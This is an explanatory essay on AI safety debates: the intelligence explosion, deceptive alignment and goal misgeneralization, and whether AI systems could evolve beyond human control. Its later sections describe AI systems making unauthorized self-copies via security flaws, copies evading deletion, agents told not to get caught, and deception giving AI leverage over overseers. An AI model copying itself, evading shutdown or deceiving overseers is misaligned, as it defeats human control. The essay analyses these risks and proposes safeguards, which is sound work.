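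In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this idea on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

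Yudkowsky's case drew heavily on evolution. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to turn the first nervous systems into human brains, and its method hardly changed in that time. Human brains then produced farming, science and computers in a tiny fraction of the time, although people could improve their knowledge and tools but not the design of their brains. An AI that could redesign itself would not have that limit, so each improvement could help it find the next.

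Hanson replied by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly develop a set of tools that improve one another. It would emerge once its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, at most three such bursts in human history substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

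The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had a clear plan for improving its own tools and a long head start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

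Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. He thought this partly explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure what the term meant and didn't see why AIs would build on their own success more than human teams do.

They also disagreed about how far one competitor could get ahead. Hanson pointed out that the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while the inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. He attributed the difference mainly to information spreading more easily. AI research has so far been more like industry. For example, the free system CodeEvolve soon caught up with AlphaEvolve on several problems.

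Evolution is a poor model of a system that understands and redesigns itself. Evolution relies on blind mutations and on every intermediate design surviving, while an engineer, human or artificial, can work out why a design fails, change several parts at once and test the result before using it. This is a reason to expect redesign to be faster than evolution, but we can't infer from it how fast redesign would be or whether the improvements would continue.

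People's rapid progress isn't a precedent for self-redesign either, because their brains stayed much the same. The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a related objection in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Pope argued that our ancestors progressed slowly because genes can't pass on what a person learns, so most of it died with them until culture let knowledge accumulate. AI developers don't face this obstacle, because they train models on accumulated human knowledge from the start. Pope allowed that AI could still advance very quickly by doing AI research, but evolution provides no example of that.

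Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require intelligence to be easy to evolve. Human progress was equally fast whether our evolution was likely or a fluke. For the same reason, showing that intelligence is easy to evolve would not show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

### How fast could self-improvement go?

The disagreement depends on how the effort needed for each further unit of ability changes as an AI improves. Suppose, as a simple model, that the effort an AI can put into improving itself is proportional to its ability, and that its first doubling in ability takes nine months. The change in required effort then determines how quickly it improves after that.

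| When ability doubles, each further unit takes | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much effort | 4.5 months | 2.25 months | 18 months |
| The same effort | 9 months | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Twice as much effort | 18 months | 36 months | about 770 years |

In the top row, ability would become infinite after 18 months. Bostrom used a similar model in *Superintelligence* (2014), where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nobody expects literally infinite intelligence, but the model shows that small changes in the assumptions can lead to an explosion or prevent one.

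In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks the evidence points away from an intelligence explosion. He first argues that claims about such extreme growth need very strong evidence. Fast growth often slows down. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

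Thorstad adds that physical limits or a single bottleneck could slow the whole process. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instant and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Better AI also needs new chips, factories and power plants, and nobody can suddenly start building these thousands of times faster.

Thorstad's example of computer chips is harder to interpret. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which multiplied it by roughly three million. Keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Each doubling became harder, and Thorstad infers that hardware improvements did too. But each doubling also added twice as many transistors as the one before, so the effort needed per added transistor, which is what matters in Bostrom's model, fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

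So the example counts against an explosion only if intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors. Thorstad argues that it does, because exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether gains look linear depends on the measure. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and every further 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of expected scores. Without a measure of the ability to do AI research, we can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

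Thorstad's criticism is more convincing as a reply to people who confidently predict an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, for example, argued that increases in intelligence lead to at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of improvement. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

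### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI already does much of the work of developing AI. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures, which show that its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025. Anthropic also says that handing over more of AI development to AI is speeding up its work. According to the company, AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and reaching that point isn't inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

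The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster research has become. If programming used to take 30% of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. AI can also help with the other 70%, by choosing experiments and interpreting results, but experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips.

AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training is a more direct example of AI improving AI, but it cut training time by only 1%. If each new model cut training time by another 1%, training would take about 10% less time after ten models. An intelligence explosion would need much larger cuts, or cuts that grew from one model to the next.

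Most existing systems that improve themselves without people don't improve faster as they go. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most self-improvement loops of this kind level off quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting its own code, but could not change the language model it used. These systems are much smaller than a company that uses each model to help develop the next, so their plateaus don't rule out faster growth at such a company. The evidence from 2026 shows that AI does a large and growing share of AI research, but it doesn't yet show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

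### Can selection produce minds with different goals?

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but many people choose not to have children. AI safety researchers often cite this as a warning that an AI rewarded for one thing in training might end up pursuing something else.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made this idea more precise in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it was the inventor who searched for a good design. Training is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that do well on an objective. Sometimes the network it finds will also be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

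Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Training favors any network that does well on the training objective.
2. On some tasks, a network that plans toward a goal of its own will do well.
3. Several different goals can lead to equally good results during training.
4. Training can therefore produce a network that plans toward the wrong goal, and nobody may notice until it encounters a new situation.

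For example, suppose engineers train an agent to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that learns to seek doors will get the same score as one that learns to seek red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things will still navigate skillfully, but to the furniture instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A network with the wrong goal might understand the training objective and pursue it only as a means to its own goal. Good behavior in training would then be poor evidence of what the network will do later.

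In this comparison, evolution corresponds to training and the brain to the network. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that worked for their ancestors. People make plans, but for things like comfort and friendship rather than for spreading their genes. Hubinger and colleagues offered the analogy mainly as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof", and they expected it to fail under close examination.

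Pope questions how much we can learn from this one case. Evolution shaped adult minds only indirectly, through genes that build a brain with a few basic rewards, such as the pleasure of sweet food. Each person's values then develop over a lifetime of learning. Pope thinks this learning is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, much as Byrnes compared the genome to source code.

Pope also questions whether modern people are an example of an agent whose goals fail in a new environment. People today learn to love ice cream because they grow up eating it, which our ancestors never did. This is like training a new agent on different data, not like moving a finished agent from red doors to blue ones. Evolution also couldn't reward a desire to spread one's genes when no ancestor understood genes, and it had no way to correct people once they invented contraception. AI developers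 can examine individual answers and change the training when they find a problem.

These differences weaken the evolutionary comparison considerably, but they don't remove the problem. Even if a lifetime of learning is the better comparison, people don't end up wanting only what their brains reward. Many refuse a drug because they know how much they would enjoy it. And closer supervision helps only if the training includes cases where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. For a program trained only on mazes with red doors, adding a few mazes with blue doors might help, but adding more with red doors would not. Developers are much better placed than evolution to add such cases, if they know which ones are missing.

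AI experiments also provide evidence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end. The experiment shows that an ability can carry over to a new situation when the intended behavior does not, though it doesn't show that the agent was planning toward a goal represented inside it.

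The argument about goals therefore doesn't depend on whether programs could evolve intelligence. Even if human evolution was a fluke, it still produced minds that want something other than what selection favored. But a single case can't show how often this happens. Experiments on trained networks are much better evidence of that than evolution is.

### Will AI systems themselves evolve?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI however people build it. He applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some spread more widely than others. He expects this process to favor "selfish" AI, meaning systems that behave in ways that help them spread at the expense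 of others, whether or not they intend to.

For example, two companies might use AI agents to increase their profits. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies may copy it. Similarly, an AI that people become emotionally attached to is harder to switch off, and one that makes a company dependent on it is harder to replace. If generations of AI take minutes instead of decades, such traits could spread quickly.

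This argument does not depend on evolution being able to produce intelligence in software, because engineers supply the intelligence. Selection only has to change which systems are common, which is much easier than turning simple programs into intelligent ones.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but reply that dogs meet them too. Breeders made many dogs less selfish by selecting gentle, obedient ones and preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could choose the AI that is best at killing.

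Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He argued that people who select AI under competitive pressure are not really free to choose, because a company that rejects a useful but risky system may lose to one that accepts it. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made other technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments set strict rules.

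The airline example works because the customers themselves die in a crash. A company may be satisfied with an AI that misleads other people or breaks the law without getting caught. Selection by customers can only remove the faults that customers notice and care about, so regulation has to deal with the rest. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI will be harder than regulating aircraft, because AI has many more uses and engineers understand it less well.

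It helps to distinguish where changes come from and what decides which versions spread. The examples below show that these can vary independently.

| | People decide what spreads | Survival and copying decide what spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Random changes** | AutoML-Zero | Tierra |
| **Changes made with understanding** | AlphaEvolve, Darwin Gödel Machine | AI agents that copy and rewrite themselves without supervision |

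Boudry and Friederich think that who does the selecting matters most. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced without human control and competed for resources. But they doubt that a superintelligent AI would let blind selection shape it when it could plan its own development. They say this would not make it safe, because the danger would then come from its goals rather than from natural selection.

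### The 2026 debate about evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two of whom are evolutionary biologists, warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes even the breeder scenario, in which people select the traits, as risky. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, such as giving more milk. AI developers select for intelligence, which could make AI better at deceiving them. This difference is probably the strongest objection to the comparison with domestication. It doesn't show that AI will want to escape, only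 that people may be breeding AI that is able to.

Müller and colleagues also argue that incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a billion copies of a program are spreading without permission. In each round, every copy turns into ten and people then delete 99% of them, so the population shrinks to a tenth of its size. But one copy has a change that lets half of its descendants avoid deletion, so its line grows fivefold each round. After six rounds, there are about 1,000 ordinary copies and more than 15,000 resistant ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

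The calculation assumes that programs are already reproducing outside human control and that one of them has a heritable way to avoid deletion. Boudry doubts that we are near this point. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest, though he agrees that discussions of AI risk pay too little attention to evolution and notes that people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

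In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Evolution needs more than copying. If every copy is identical, selection has no differences to act on, and if people can easily find and delete the copies, none will last long enough to matter.

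Another argument is that breeders can judge a complicated AI only by its behavior, so they may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. This is a good reason to be careful with any widely used AI, whether or not it evolves.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI would try to deceive its breeders about being selfish only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolves. Boudry has since proposed that deception emerges from training. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it evolves or comes from training, gives an AI leverage over people that could help it gain the ability to reproduce. If the deception comes from training, this is a coherent path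 to the ecosystem scenario, but it starts with the problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, and natural selection plays no part in that first step.

Estep doubts that natural selection explains much about AI today, because there are no large populations of variants that reproduce and die. He thinks AI companies already protect their models from theft and interference, improve them, and acquire more chips and electricity for them, as a selfish AI would do for itself. Control could gradually pass to AI this way even if no AI wanted it. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two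 microbes that produced complex cells, and calls the idea still speculative.

Domestication can also fail without anyone intending it. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, describes how domesticated populations sometimes establish themselves in the wild even though domestication has made them less suited to it. An AI system might likewise escape control through an ordinary mistake, so people's control of AI today is not enough reason to assume that they will always have it.

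Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for the conditions of evolution directly. They would ask five questions about an AI system:

- Can it copy itself or start new instances?
- Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next?
- Can it change them, for example by rewriting its code?
- Does anything favor some versions over others, such as test scores or sales?
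- Can it act on the outside world through a browser, cloud computers or robots?

The Darwin Gödel Machine already meets several of these conditions. Its agents rewrite their own code, their descendants inherit the changes, and the system favors some versions over others based on test scores. But people started the search, chose its tests and could stop it at any time. A useful assessment would therefore also need to cover whether people can still stop every copy. Rana and Singh propose ways to check this, including records of each system's ancestry, a ban on acquiring cloud computing without permission, and shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.
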